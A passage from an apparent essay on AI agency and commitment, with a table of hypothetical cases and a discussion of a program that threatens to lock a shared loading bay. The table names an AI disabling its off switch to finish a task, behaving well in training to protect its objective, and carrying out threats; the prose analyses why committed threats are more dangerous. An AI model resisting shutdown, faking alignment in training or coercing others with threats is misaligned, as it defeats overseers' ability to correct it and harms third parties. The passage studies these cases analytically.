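| A loop keeps requesting and taking harmful steps | no, the loop supplies the goal | no |
| A system disables its off switch to finish a task | no | no |
| A system behaves well in training to protect its objective | yes, if each training round is a task | no |
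| A system carries out a threat that no longer benefits it | no | yes |

The threat differs from the other cases because searching again would undermine it. Suppose a program threatens to lock a shared loading bay for a day unless a rival's robots leave. If they stay, locking the bay would also stop the program's own deliveries. A program that searched again at that point would leave the bay open, unless it considered how backing down would affect its later threats, and a rival who knew this could ignore the threat. A program that kept to its threats would be more dangerous because a rival could not safely ignore them, just as a person who kept to her intentions could collect the money in the toxin puzzle.

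Commitment can also make a system safer. An agent that was committed to staying within its permissions, and did not reconsider whenever a shortcut scored higher, would reject harmful sequences of actions that a new search might choose.
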